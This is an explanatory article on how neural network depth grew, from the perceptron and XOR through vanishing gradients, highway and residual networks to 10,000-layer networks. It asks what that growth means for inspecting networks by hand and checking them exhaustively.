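# From shallow to deep neural networks: how depth grew and what it changed for inspection and exhaustive checking

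## What counts as a layer, and what it means to analyse a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small, similar steps. Each step multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Such networks recognise speech and images and run current chatbots.

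A network's steps come in layers, and the number of layers has grown. In an explainer published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in April 2017, Larry Hardesty wrote that networks had one layer in the 1960s, two or three in the 1980s and as many as 50 by 2017. According to many accounts, this growth ended two ways of analysing a network: reading its parts one by one, and checking what it does in every possible case. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "layer", "reading" and "checking" mean.

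### Units, weights and layers

The smallest working part of a network is the unit (other names are neuron and node). Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it with a short formula. A unit has one weight w for each of its inputs x, plus one extra number, the bias b, and it computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then applies a fixed non-linear function to z and outputs the result. In their example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so z = 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers set during training.

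A layer is a group of units that compute at the same step, and its width is the number of units in it. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that they are called hidden because the training examples show what the last layer should produce but not what the layers before it should produce. Depth is the number of layers a signal passes through in sequence.

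Without the non-linear function, two consecutive layers amount to two matrix multiplications, which can be replaced by a single multiplication by the product of the two matrices. By the same reasoning, one linear layer can compute anything that a hundred purely linear layers can.

### A network small enough to read and to check

XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two binary inputs and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it. Such a unit splits the plane of possible inputs with one straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). The linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

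One hidden layer with two units is enough. In the solution that Jurafsky and Martin print, all four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Those nine parameters are the whole network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | Output y | XOR |
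|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person can understand this network. The unit h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and h₂ stays at zero unless both are. The output is the count, minus two when h₂ is on. Knowing this, a person can also predict the effect of a change. For example, replacing the −2 with −1 would make the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, which is ordinary "or".

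A person can check it too, since there are only four possible inputs and the table lists them all. The check also extends to the infinitely many inputs where x₁ and x₂ are any numbers from 0 to 1. Let s be their sum. When s is at most 1, h₂ is zero and the output is s. When s exceeds 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. So as s grows from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, never leaving that range. This proof covers every input in the square, and it is short because the square splits into just two linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which a ReLU network behaves as one linear function. Each region has an activation pattern, a record of which ReLU units are on. In one region only h₁ is on, and in the other both hidden units are on.

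Both kinds of analysis succeed here partly because the network has a single hidden layer and partly because somebody chose its weights by hand. *Deep Feedforward Networks* presents the same solution and warns that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not normally find such whole numbers. A trained network of the same shape could compute XOR just as well with nine untidy decimals, but would take longer to read.

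### Why the number of layers depends on who counts

The XOR network has one, two or three layers, depending on how they are counted. Jurafsky and Martin leave out the input layer and count the output layer, which gives two. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, treats the input units as the first layer, which gives three, but when he bounds the depth of an architecture he counts only the layers after the input, which gives two. Counting only hidden layers gives one. Bengio, in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, counts levels of composed non-linear operations, and his "two or three levels" correspond to one or two hidden layers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, is a 1-layer network by Jurafsky and Martin's rule, but it consists of a multiplication, an addition and a sigmoid, so counting each operation as a layer gives three.

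The line between shallow and deep is also unsettled. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) defines a network as deep if it has more than one hidden layer. A diagram in Communications of the ACM allows a "simple" network up to two hidden layers, and Bengio's shallow architectures have one to three levels. A network with two hidden layers is therefore deep by the first definition and shallow by the other two. Schmidhuber asked experts where the line falls and got no conclusive answer, so he settled for labelling problems of depth greater than ten "very deep".

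These differences come to a layer or two in small networks, but they are much larger in transformers, the design most language models use. A transformer processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a list of numbers for each token. Its repeated part, the transformer block, usually has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted average of information from others, with weights that depend on the content. The feed-forward sublayer then works on each token separately and is itself a small network with one hidden layer. A transformer with 61 blocks therefore has 61 layers if one counts blocks and 122 if one counts sublayers. Counting weight matrices, as one would in a plain network, gives 244, because each sublayer in the standard design contains two in sequence. All three counts are valid, so the layers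 of a "61-layer" transformer and a "50-layer" image network may have been counted in different ways.

Transformers raise another difficulty, because a signal need not go through every sublayer. Each sublayer has a residual connection, a link that adds the sublayer's input to its output, so the sublayer computes a change to a running total. The XOR network can also be given a link around its hidden layer. Its first hidden unit never receives a negative sum from binary inputs, so its ReLU has no effect, and a direct link from the inputs to the output can replace it: y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h₂. Part of the signal then skips the hidden layer. Under Schmidhuber's definition, a unit's layer depends on the longest path that reaches it from an input. The altered XOR network therefore still has one hidden layer, and the transformer still has 122 sublayers, even though its residual connections let a signal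 bypass all of them.

Some models run the same layers several times. If a model stores four blocks and runs the sequence eight times, a signal passes through 32 blocks. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained models of this kind, and ordinary ones with separate parameters at every layer, to classify images and solve mazes. The models with repeated layers showed the same gains from depth and the same progression from simple to complex features, often with far fewer parameters. For these tasks, at least, counting every pass through a block describes what the model does better than counting the stored blocks, although anyone reading the weights has only four blocks to inspect.

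Depth is hardest to define for recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each time step to the next. Unrolling such a network means drawing one copy of it per time step, each connected to the one before. *How to Construct Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) points out that the usual definition of depth does not carry over simply. Even the plainest recurrent network is deep once unrolled, because an early input reaches a late output only through many non-linear steps. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) calls the same plain network shallow because it measures depth within a single time step.

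The longest path through a recurrent network also depends on where the designer adds layers. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) gives two formulas for its length over T time steps. If d recurrent layers sit on top of one another, the length is d + T − 1, because a signal can climb the stack only once as it moves through time. If the d layers sit inside the step from each hidden state to the next, the signal crosses all of them at every step, and the length is d × T. With three layers and 100 time steps, the lengths are 102 and 300. *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly uses two measures of depth. Recurrent depth governs how the path grows over long stretches of time, and feedforward depth dominates over short ones. Chatbots similarly take each token they produce as input for the next, so a 61-block model that writes 1,000 tokens runs its stack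 of blocks about 1,000 times, with later runs depending on earlier ones.

From here on, depth means the number of layers on the longest route from input to output. Each figure has a stated unit, which is hidden layers for plain networks, unless the sentence gives another, and blocks for transformers. A layer that runs repeatedly counts once per run, with the number of stored layers listed alongside. For recurrent networks, depth is counted over one time step unless the sentence gives a number of steps.

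### Reading, checking and testing

In manual inspection, a person works out what individual units or connections do. If this succeeds, the explanation helps predict the effects of changes, such as how changing the −2 can turn XOR into "or". But success does not automatically guarantee that the explanation holds for inputs the person did not have in mind. For example, "h₁ counts the ones" is a fair description for binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) h₁ equals 1 although neither input does.

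Exhaustive checking means establishing that a property holds for every input in a stated set, either by checking each input or by a proof that covers them all. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof or looks for a counterexample. The resulting guarantee doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. Checking the four rows of the XOR table would be just as conclusive if nobody could make sense of the network's weights. But the guarantee covers only the stated property and set of inputs. Suppose an engineer wants the XOR network to tolerate noise, so that inputs near 0 or 1 give nearly the same answer as their rounded values. The network is correct on all four binary inputs but fails this requirement at (0.6, 0.6), where it outputs 0.8 even though the inputs round to (1, 1), for which XOR is 0.

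Ordinary testing is weaker than either. The tester runs the network on chosen inputs and checks whether each output is correct. If those inputs are drawn at random from the ones the network will meet in use, the tester can also estimate how often it errs. Testing cannot rule out a rare failure on an untested input. One way researchers have tried to make test sets more thorough is to measure the share of units that a set switches on, but even a perfect score can mean little. In the XOR network, the single input (1,1) switches on both hidden units, yet a network that answered 0 to everything would pass the same test.

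Reading a network and checking it can therefore fail separately. A verifier may prove a property of a network that no one can read, and a person may understand a unit well without being able to prove anything about the whole network.

### The claim in four premises

Versions of the claim are easy to find in the press. BigDATAwire's *Dealing with Deep Learning’s Big Black Box Problem* (2017) traces the lack of clarity to the basic architecture, with its many stacked hidden layers. In the same article Stephen Brobst, chief technology officer of the data company Teradata, contrasts "linear mathematics", which he finds easy to explain, with multi-layered networks, which are "very non-linear" and "much more opaque". Scientific American described deciphering a network as "exponentially harder" than it had been 25 years earlier, when the roboticist Dean Pomerleau was working with a small network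 mounted in a van. Put as an argument, and with exhaustive checking included, the claim has four premises:

1. Networks became much deeper.
2. A person cannot read a deep network by hand.
3. Nobody can check a deep network exhaustively.
4. Depth is the cause of both failures.

The first three premises could all be true and the fourth false, and the press versions give the fourth little support. Brobst contrasts linear with non-linear functions, but non-linearity arrives with the first hidden layer, and the XOR network is non-linear and can be fully understood. Scientific American pointed to an explosion in "complexity and application", which includes much more than depth. Hardesty's explainer even contains some evidence against the fourth premise. By his account, the strategies of 1980s networks with two or three layers were already "indecipherable", while in 2017, when networks had up to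 50 layers, researchers were beginning to find ways to work them out. This is a journalist's summary, not a measurement, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if depth made networks harder to understand.

As networks became deeper, they also became wider, gained parameters and took larger inputs. Larger inputs multiply the cases to check, whatever the number of layers. Training also produces weights that no person chose. To show that depth itself makes networks harder to inspect or check, one would have to vary depth while holding these other factors constant. That is awkward in an ordinary network because a new layer brings new parameters. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units after another of the same width adds 1,000 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, just over a million numbers. Repeating layers avoids this problem, since a model that runs its four stored blocks sixteen times instead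 of eight is twice as deep but has the same number of weights.

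## Why networks stayed shallow for decades, and what made hundreds of layers trainable

The definition of a neural network doesn't limit its depth, and a few researchers trained networks of several layers as early as the 1960s. But most networks stayed shallow because deeper ones were hard to train, and each later increase in depth came after researchers removed a particular obstacle to training.

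### An error signal for the hidden layers

Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957 to sort inputs into two classes. When the output differs from the right answer, the perceptron's learning rule shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The rule needs a right answer for each unit it trains, and only output units have one. So in the multilayer perceptron that Rosenblatt proposed in 1958, the hidden layer kept its random starting weights, and training changed only the output weights.

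Two early methods did train multilayer networks, but neither became the common way of training. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method that could train many layers, and a 1971 paper described a network trained this way with the equivalent of eight layers. In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari published a gradient-descent method for multilayer networks, which his student Saito tried on a five-layer network with two adjustable layers.

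Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, from the output backwards, how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. For example, if the weight from h₂ to the output in the XOR network has reached −1.5 instead of −2, the input (1,1) gives an output of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, when it should be 0. Raising h₂ by a small amount lowers the output by 1.5 times that amount, so the weights leading into h₂ should change to raise it. Repeating this step carries the error signal back through any number of layers.

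Seppo Linnainmaa published backpropagation in its modern form in 1970, Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1982, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. It could in principle train networks with any number of layers, but most networks of the period had only one or two hidden layers.

### Why one hidden layer seemed enough

A mathematical result of 1989 made this look like no great loss. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved what are now known as universal approximation theorems. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there is a network g with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units,

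g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ),

that differs from f by less than ε at every point of the set.

The case of one input shows why. A sigmoid unit with a very large weight is almost a step, close to 0 on one side of a threshold and close to 1 on the other. Adding up steps of different heights gives a staircase, which can follow any continuous curve if it has enough steps. If the curve runs from x = 0 to x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1, about 50 hidden units can form a staircase of 50 steps, each 0.02 wide, that stays within about 0.01 of the curve.

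The theorem puts no limit on n, however, and it does not guarantee that training will find the weights. With ten inputs instead of one, a grid with the same spacing has 50¹⁰ cells, almost 10¹⁷. Better constructions than a grid exist, but some functions still need far more units in one wide layer than in several thin ones. The theorems therefore settled whether a shallow network could represent a function, but not whether building or training it was practical. Still, they gave researchers a respectable reason to give up on a third hidden layer that they could not train.

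### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Sepp Hochreiter explained in his 1991 diploma thesis why additional layers refused to learn. Backpropagation produces a gradient, the list of derivatives that tells gradient descent how the error changes with each weight. The trouble is easiest to see in a chain with one unit per layer, where each unit computes hₖ = σ(zₖ) and zₖ = wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ. By the chain rule, the effect of one unit on the next is

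∂hₖ/∂hₖ₋₁ = wₖσ′(zₖ),

and the effect of the input on the output of layer L is the product of all these factors:

∂h_L/∂h₀ = w₁σ′(z₁) × w₂σ′(z₂) × … × w_Lσ′(z_L).

The slope of the sigmoid is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest when σ(z) = 0.5, so the slope is at most 0.25. If every weight has size 1, each layer multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25. After ten layers at most 0.25¹⁰ of it is left, or about one millionth, and after twenty layers at most about one millionth of a millionth. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to these derivatives, so the early layers hardly change, and the late layers are trained on nearly random features.

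That is the favourable case. A unit with output 0.9 has a slope of only 0.09, and the slopes of ten such units in a row multiply to less than one ten-billionth.

Larger weights can make the gradient too large instead. With weights of 8 and slopes of 0.25, each layer doubles the gradient. Ten layers multiply it by 1,024 and fifty by about 10¹⁵, so a single training step moves the weights in the early layers far from any useful value. Large weights also tend to push a sigmoid unit towards 0 or 1, where its slope is almost zero and the gradient vanishes.

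Real layers have many units, so the single factors become matrices, but the compounding is the same. If each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by 0.9, ten layers leave 35% of the signal, which is enough for a network to learn, but a hundred layers leave only 0.003%. With a factor of 1.1, the signal grows about 2.6 times over ten layers and almost 14,000 times over a hundred. A deep network therefore needs a weight scale that keeps the factor very close to 1, while a shallow network tolerates a badly chosen scale.

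The problem was worst in recurrent networks. They apply the same weights at every time step, so over 100 steps the gradient can be multiplied by the same factor 100 times. In 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) to address this. Its memory cells carry their contents from one step to the next with a fixed weight of 1, so the factor stays at 1 however many steps there are. A version of the same idea for networks without recurrence came only in 2015.

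### From a few layers to twenty-two

In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around the problem by training a deep network one layer at a time, without labels. Each layer learned to model the output of the layer below, so at this stage the error signal never had to cross more than one layer. They then trained the whole stack together, starting from weights that already picked up useful patterns. This layer-wise pretraining revived interest in depth, although simpler methods soon replaced it for most purposes.

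The ReLU helped make deeper networks trainable. Its slope is exactly 1 for every positive sum, so a unit that is on passes the gradient back multiplied only by its weights. A sigmoid unit also multiplies the gradient by its slope, which is at most 0.25. A ReLU unit that is off passes nothing back, but usually enough others are on for the gradient to reach earlier layers.

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio then proposed better starting weights in 2010, and a group at Microsoft Research did the same for ReLUs in 2015. Suppose each unit has n inputs and its weights are drawn independently with mean zero and variance v. The variance of a unit's weighted sum is then n × v times the mean square of its inputs. A ReLU sets the negative half of the sums to zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by nv/2, so v = 2/n keeps it constant. With v =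 1/n, the mean square halves at every layer, leaving about a billionth after 30 layers. In *Highway Networks* (2015), Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber noted that training of deep plain networks stalls at the beginning without this kind of initialisation.

Initialisation controls the signal only at the start of training, because the weights then change. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, controls it throughout training. For each unit, it takes the weighted sum of inputs for every example in the current batch, subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift.

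Graphics processors (GPUs) made long training runs practical, though they did not help with the gradient problem. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two of them for five to six days to train AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet has eight layers and uses ReLUs. Like the other image networks below, it is convolutional, meaning that most of its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and apply the same weights at every position. Published depths for these networks normally count the layers with weights, including the output layer. This section does the same from here on, so AlexNet's eight layers include seven hidden layers.

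Two years later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reported large gains from increasing depth to 16 to 19 layers while using small filters of three by three pixels. These networks are known as VGG, after the Oxford research group that developed them. GoogLeNet, from the same year, has 22 layers. Both still needed help with training. Simonyan and Zisserman trained in several stages, and GoogLeNet's designers attached extra classifiers to intermediate layers so that an error signal entered partway up as well as at the top.

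Within a few years, the share of ImageNet photographs whose correct label was among a system's five best guesses rose from about 84% to about 95%. Srivastava and colleagues credit ensembles (several networks whose answers are combined) and smaller filters along with greater depth, though the gain is sometimes attributed to depth alone.

### Highway networks

In 2014, Adriana Romero and colleagues reported that ordinary backpropagation worked only up to five layers for networks limited to about 250,000 parameters and 30 million multiplications. To go deeper, they first trained a shallow "teacher" network and used its outputs to guide the training of the deeper one.

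A highway network needs no teacher. Each layer computes its usual transformation H(x), and also a gate T(x) between 0 and 1 that decides how much of it to use:

y = H(x) × T(x) + x × (1 − T(x)).

The layer copies its input when the gate is at 0 and acts as an ordinary layer when the gate is at 1. Srivastava and his co-authors started the gates with a negative bias. With a bias of −3, for example, the gate begins near 0.05, so the layer at first passes on about 95% of its input unchanged. Layers become more active during training as they prove useful.

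In *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) compared highway and plain networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a fair comparison, they gave both kinds about 5,000 parameters per layer, using 50 units per highway layer and 71 per plain layer, and tried 100 random training settings for each kind. Plain networks got much worse beyond 20 layers. At 100 layers, the highway network's training loss was more than a hundred times lower than the plain network's. In pilot runs, highway networks with over 1,000 layers did not stall.

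Being able to train a network with 100 layers does not necessarily make the extra layers useful. The 50- and 100-layer highway networks performed only about as well as those with 10 or 20 layers. In a 50-layer network trained on MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues found that most of the change in the signal happened in roughly the first 15 layers, and most values passed through the rest nearly unaltered. MNIST is an easy task, though, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the signal kept changing for about 40 layers.

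### The degradation experiment

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) gave the clearest demonstration that depth itself could hurt training. They trained plain convolutional networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. All had batch normalisation and well-scaled starting weights. The 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one on the training images as well as the test images. A 110-layer plain network got more than 60% of images wrong.

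The 56-layer network could not fit even its training examples, which rules out overfitting, the obvious explanation. An overfitted network has learned its training examples too closely and fails on new ones, so its training error is low and its test error is high.

The 56-layer network had enough capacity to match the 20-layer one. Inserting 36 layers that copy their input into the trained 20-layer network would produce a 56-layer network with exactly the same error. A ReLU layer can copy non-negative inputs perfectly if each unit has a weight of 1 from its counterpart in the layer below and 0 from all others. Some setting of the deep network's weights would therefore have performed at least as well as the shallow network, but training failed to find one. Kaiming He and his co-authors called this the degradation problem.

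Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain why their deep plain networks trained poorly. They checked that the gradients had healthy sizes, and tripling the number of training steps did not fix the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, but did not establish the cause.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" made deeper networks easier to train by putting a residual connection around every few layers. Each block then computes y = x + F(x), where F is usually two or three convolutional layers. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training can approach that by shrinking the weights in F towards zero. This is much easier than finding the precise pattern of ones and zeros that the weights would need without the connection. Networks of such blocks are called residual networks, or ResNets.

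The comparison on ImageNet isolates the effect of the added connections well, since these bring no extra parameters:

| Error on ImageNet validation images (%) | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| Residual | 27.88 | 25.03 |

At 18 layers the connections made almost no difference to the final error, although training went faster. With them, the 34-layer network's error was nearly three percentage points lower than the 18-layer network's, whereas without them it was higher. With further changes to the blocks, the error fell to 22.85% at 50 layers, 21.75% at 101 and 21.43% at 152, so the last 51 layers reduced it by only about a third of a point. An ensemble of six ResNets, including two with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-five error of 3.57%, against 6.66% for GoogLeNet's ensemble the year before. Hardesty's figure of "as many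 as 50" layers for 2017 was therefore well below the record by then. The 152-layer network also needed fewer multiplications than the 16-layer VGG, 11.3 billion against 15.3 billion, because its layers were thinner.

Residual connections reduce degradation but do not always remove it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss about 3.5 times worse for plain networks and 1.5 times worse for residual ones. Part of the gap may come from the training settings, because the 44-layer plain network needed a learning rate one-tenth that of the others, and all the networks were compared after a fixed amount of training.

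### Why adding the input helps the gradient

Consider first a block that handles a single number. In a plain network y = F(x), and the block multiplies the gradient by F′(x). In a residual network y = x + F(x), and the factor is

dy/dx = 1 + F′(x).

If F′ is 0.01 in every block, ten plain blocks multiply the gradient by 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, leaving it too small to be useful, while ten residual blocks multiply it by 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10.

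For whole layers the derivation is just as short, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, gave it in a follow-up. Write xₗ for the input of block l. Each block adds something to the running total, so for any later block L

x_L = xₗ + F(xₗ) + F(xₗ₊₁) + … + F(x_L₋₁).

If E is the error, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂xₗ = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂/∂xₗ [F(xₗ) + … + F(x_L₋₁)]).

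Because of the 1 in the bracket, the error signal at block L reaches block l in full, however many blocks lie between them. The path through the weights adds a second term, which would cancel the signal only if it were −1 for every example in a batch, and that is unlikely.

The formula does not prevent the gradient from growing too large. If F′ were 0.25 in each of 100 blocks, the gradient would grow by a factor of 1.25¹⁰⁰, about five billion. This does not seem to happen in trained ResNets, and one reason may be that the residual functions are small. In the 2015 paper, He and colleagues measured the outputs of individual layers and found that they were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks, and smaller still in deeper ResNets.

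The argument also requires the connection to leave the input unchanged. If each block multiplies x by some number λ before adding F(x), the 1 becomes a product of λs. A 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks, so with λ = 0.5 the direct signal shrinks to 0.5⁵⁴, less than 10⁻¹⁶. In the 2016 experiments, the unmodified 110-layer ResNet had a test error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10. Halving x in each block made training fail. Halving F(x) as well gave 12.35%, and the best version with highway-style gates gave 8.70%. A learned linear layer in the connection gave 12.22%, although it could have learned to copy its input. As in the degradation experiment, the network could represent a better solution than the one training found.

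The derivation shows that residual connections keep gradients from vanishing, but the same group reported that gradients were not vanishing in the plain networks that degraded, so it does not fully explain why residual connections helped. One possible explanation is that the average size of gradients hides differences between directions. A network might multiply changes to its input by 1.41 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. The mean square of these factors is almost exactly 1, so gradients keep their size on average, but learning along the second direction is slow. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, argue that very deep networks train well when the factors are close to 1 in all directions. They did not re-examine the ResNet experiments, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

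### A thousand layers and more

Once the obstacle was gone, researchers could test how much depth was useful. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%. But its test error was 7.93%, while the best of five 110-layer networks had reached 6.43% with less than a tenth of the parameters. This time they attributed the higher test error to overfitting, since both networks fitted the training images about equally well.

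In the original design, a ReLU follows each addition and sets the running total's negative values to zero, so the derivation above holds only approximately. The 2016 paper moved the ReLU and the normalisation inside F, ahead of the weights, which is called pre-activation. This reduced the CIFAR-10 error of a 1,001-layer network, made of 333 three-layer blocks plus one layer at either end, from 7.61% to 4.92%. Both versions had 10.2 million parameters, so part of the error that seemed to come from extreme depth came from a misplaced ReLU. The 1,001-layer network took about 27 hours to train on two GPUs.

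The deeper network did better than a 164-layer pre-activation network, which had an error of 5.46%. But the 164-layer network also had fewer parameters, only 1.7 million, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra layers or the extra parameters lowered the error. Adding layers also didn't always help. *Learning Strict Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2018) reports a validation error on CIFAR-10 of 5.96% for a 254-layer network and 5.66% for a 200-layer one. That difference is small, though, and repeated runs of the same network can differ by a few tenths of a point.

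Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, made the comparison that was missing, between depth and width at a similar number of parameters. They suspected that the direct path which makes ResNets trainable also lets blocks get away with learning very little, since nothing forces the gradient through their weights. So they used fewer blocks and made each several times wider. The CIFAR-10 results from the three papers line up as follows:

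| Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 110 | 1.7 | 6.61 |
| Original ResNet | 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93 |
| Original ResNet | 1,001 | 10.2 | 7.61 |
| Pre-activation ResNet | 164 | 1.7 | 5.46 |
| Pre-activation ResNet | 1,001 | 10.2 | 4.92 |
| Wide ResNet, 4 times as wide | 40 | 8.9 | 4.53 |
| Wide ResNet, 8 times as wide | 16 | 11.0 | 4.27 |
| Wide ResNet, 10 times as wide | 28 | 36.5 | 4.00 |

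A 16-layer network beat a 1,001-layer one of nearly the same size. Smaller training batches cut the deep network's error to 4.62%, but it still trailed. Wide networks were also much faster, because a GPU can compute the units within a layer at the same time but must compute the layers in order. The 40-layer network trained eight times as fast as the 1,001-layer one. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that residual networks get their power mainly from the residual blocks, and that extreme depth is a supplement.

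Their own results put some limits on this. With networks eight times the original width, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 4.81% with 16 layers to 4.38% with 22, then rose to 4.66% with 40, so the shallowest network did worst. On ImageNet, a doubly wide 50-layer network had an error of 21.9%, slightly better than the 22.16% of a 152-layer ResNet, with somewhat more parameters. But a doubly wide 34-layer network with 86 million parameters had a higher error (23.39%) than an ordinary 101-layer one with 44.5 million (22.44%). Zagoruyko and Komodakis could not tell whether the harder task needed more layers or the 101-layer network had a better kind of block. Either way, a few dozen layers seem to have been enough to get most of the benefit of hundreds.

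Xiao and colleagues trained the deepest networks of the period, convolutional networks with 10,000 layers, without residual connections or batch normalisation. They did this by choosing the starting weights carefully. Every filter starts with zeros everywhere except at its central position, where the weights form an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate a list of numbers but never changes its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so even across 10,000 layers these weights neither shrink nor stretch the signal in any direction. The non-linear function, tanh, has a slope of 1 at zero, and the scheme keeps its inputs close to zero.

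On MNIST, a 4,000-layer network with ordinary random initial weights of the right overall size was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 training steps. With orthogonal initial weights, it reached 95% after 10,000. Networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers all needed about the same number of passes through the training data. This suggests that residual connections are not the only way to make very deep networks trainable.

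The 10,000-layer network got 99% of MNIST's test digits right but only 82% of the CIFAR-10 images, well below the 95% of the 1,001-layer ResNet. Some of the shortfall came from shrinking the images early on to save computation. A 50-layer network that skipped this step reached 89.9%, about as good as any tanh network Xiao and colleagues could find. By their figures for width and filter size, the 10,000 layers held about 1.5 billion weights. Test accuracy for plain networks stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, so they suggested that residual connections and batch normalisation improve what a network learns as well as making it easier to train.

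## What extra layers add to the function a network computes

One hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function, so extra layers do not add to what a network can compute in principle. But they can greatly reduce the number of units the network needs. This is clearest in ReLU networks, because we can count their linear regions.

### A patchwork of linear functions

Once we fix which ReLU units are on, every remaining operation is linear, so the layers combine into one linear function. That function applies to every input that turns on the same units. The whole network therefore computes a continuous function made of linear pieces.

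A complete description of such a network could list its regions and the linear function on each. For the XOR network on the unit square, the list has two entries. Each additional region adds an entry, so the number of regions is one measure of how much there is to analyse.

A network with residual connections is still piecewise linear if its layers are, because adding the input to a piecewise linear function gives another piecewise linear function. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to transformers with piecewise linear units, but only when they process a single token. With several tokens, the attention weights depend on the content, so the function is no longer linear on each piece.

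In the first hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight boundary. The boundary is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a hyperplane (the equivalent in more dimensions) if it has more. With n units and n₀ inputs, these boundaries create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. For one input the sum is n + 1. For two inputs and six units it is 1 + 6 + 15 = 22.

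A unit in a later layer has a boundary that is straight within each region formed by the earlier layers but bends where it crosses from one region into the next. The same unit can therefore cut many regions, which is how depth can produce more regions per unit. Depth doesn't always increase the number of regions, however. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) shows a network with two inputs and three layers of two units each. Its first layer makes four regions and the later layers bring the total to 20, while a single layer of six units can make 22.

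### Forty units against a million

The best-known example of what depth can do comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts from the tent map,

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. It needs two ReLU units. The XOR network already contains it: if both of that network's inputs equal x, then h₁ − 2h₂ is exactly T(x).

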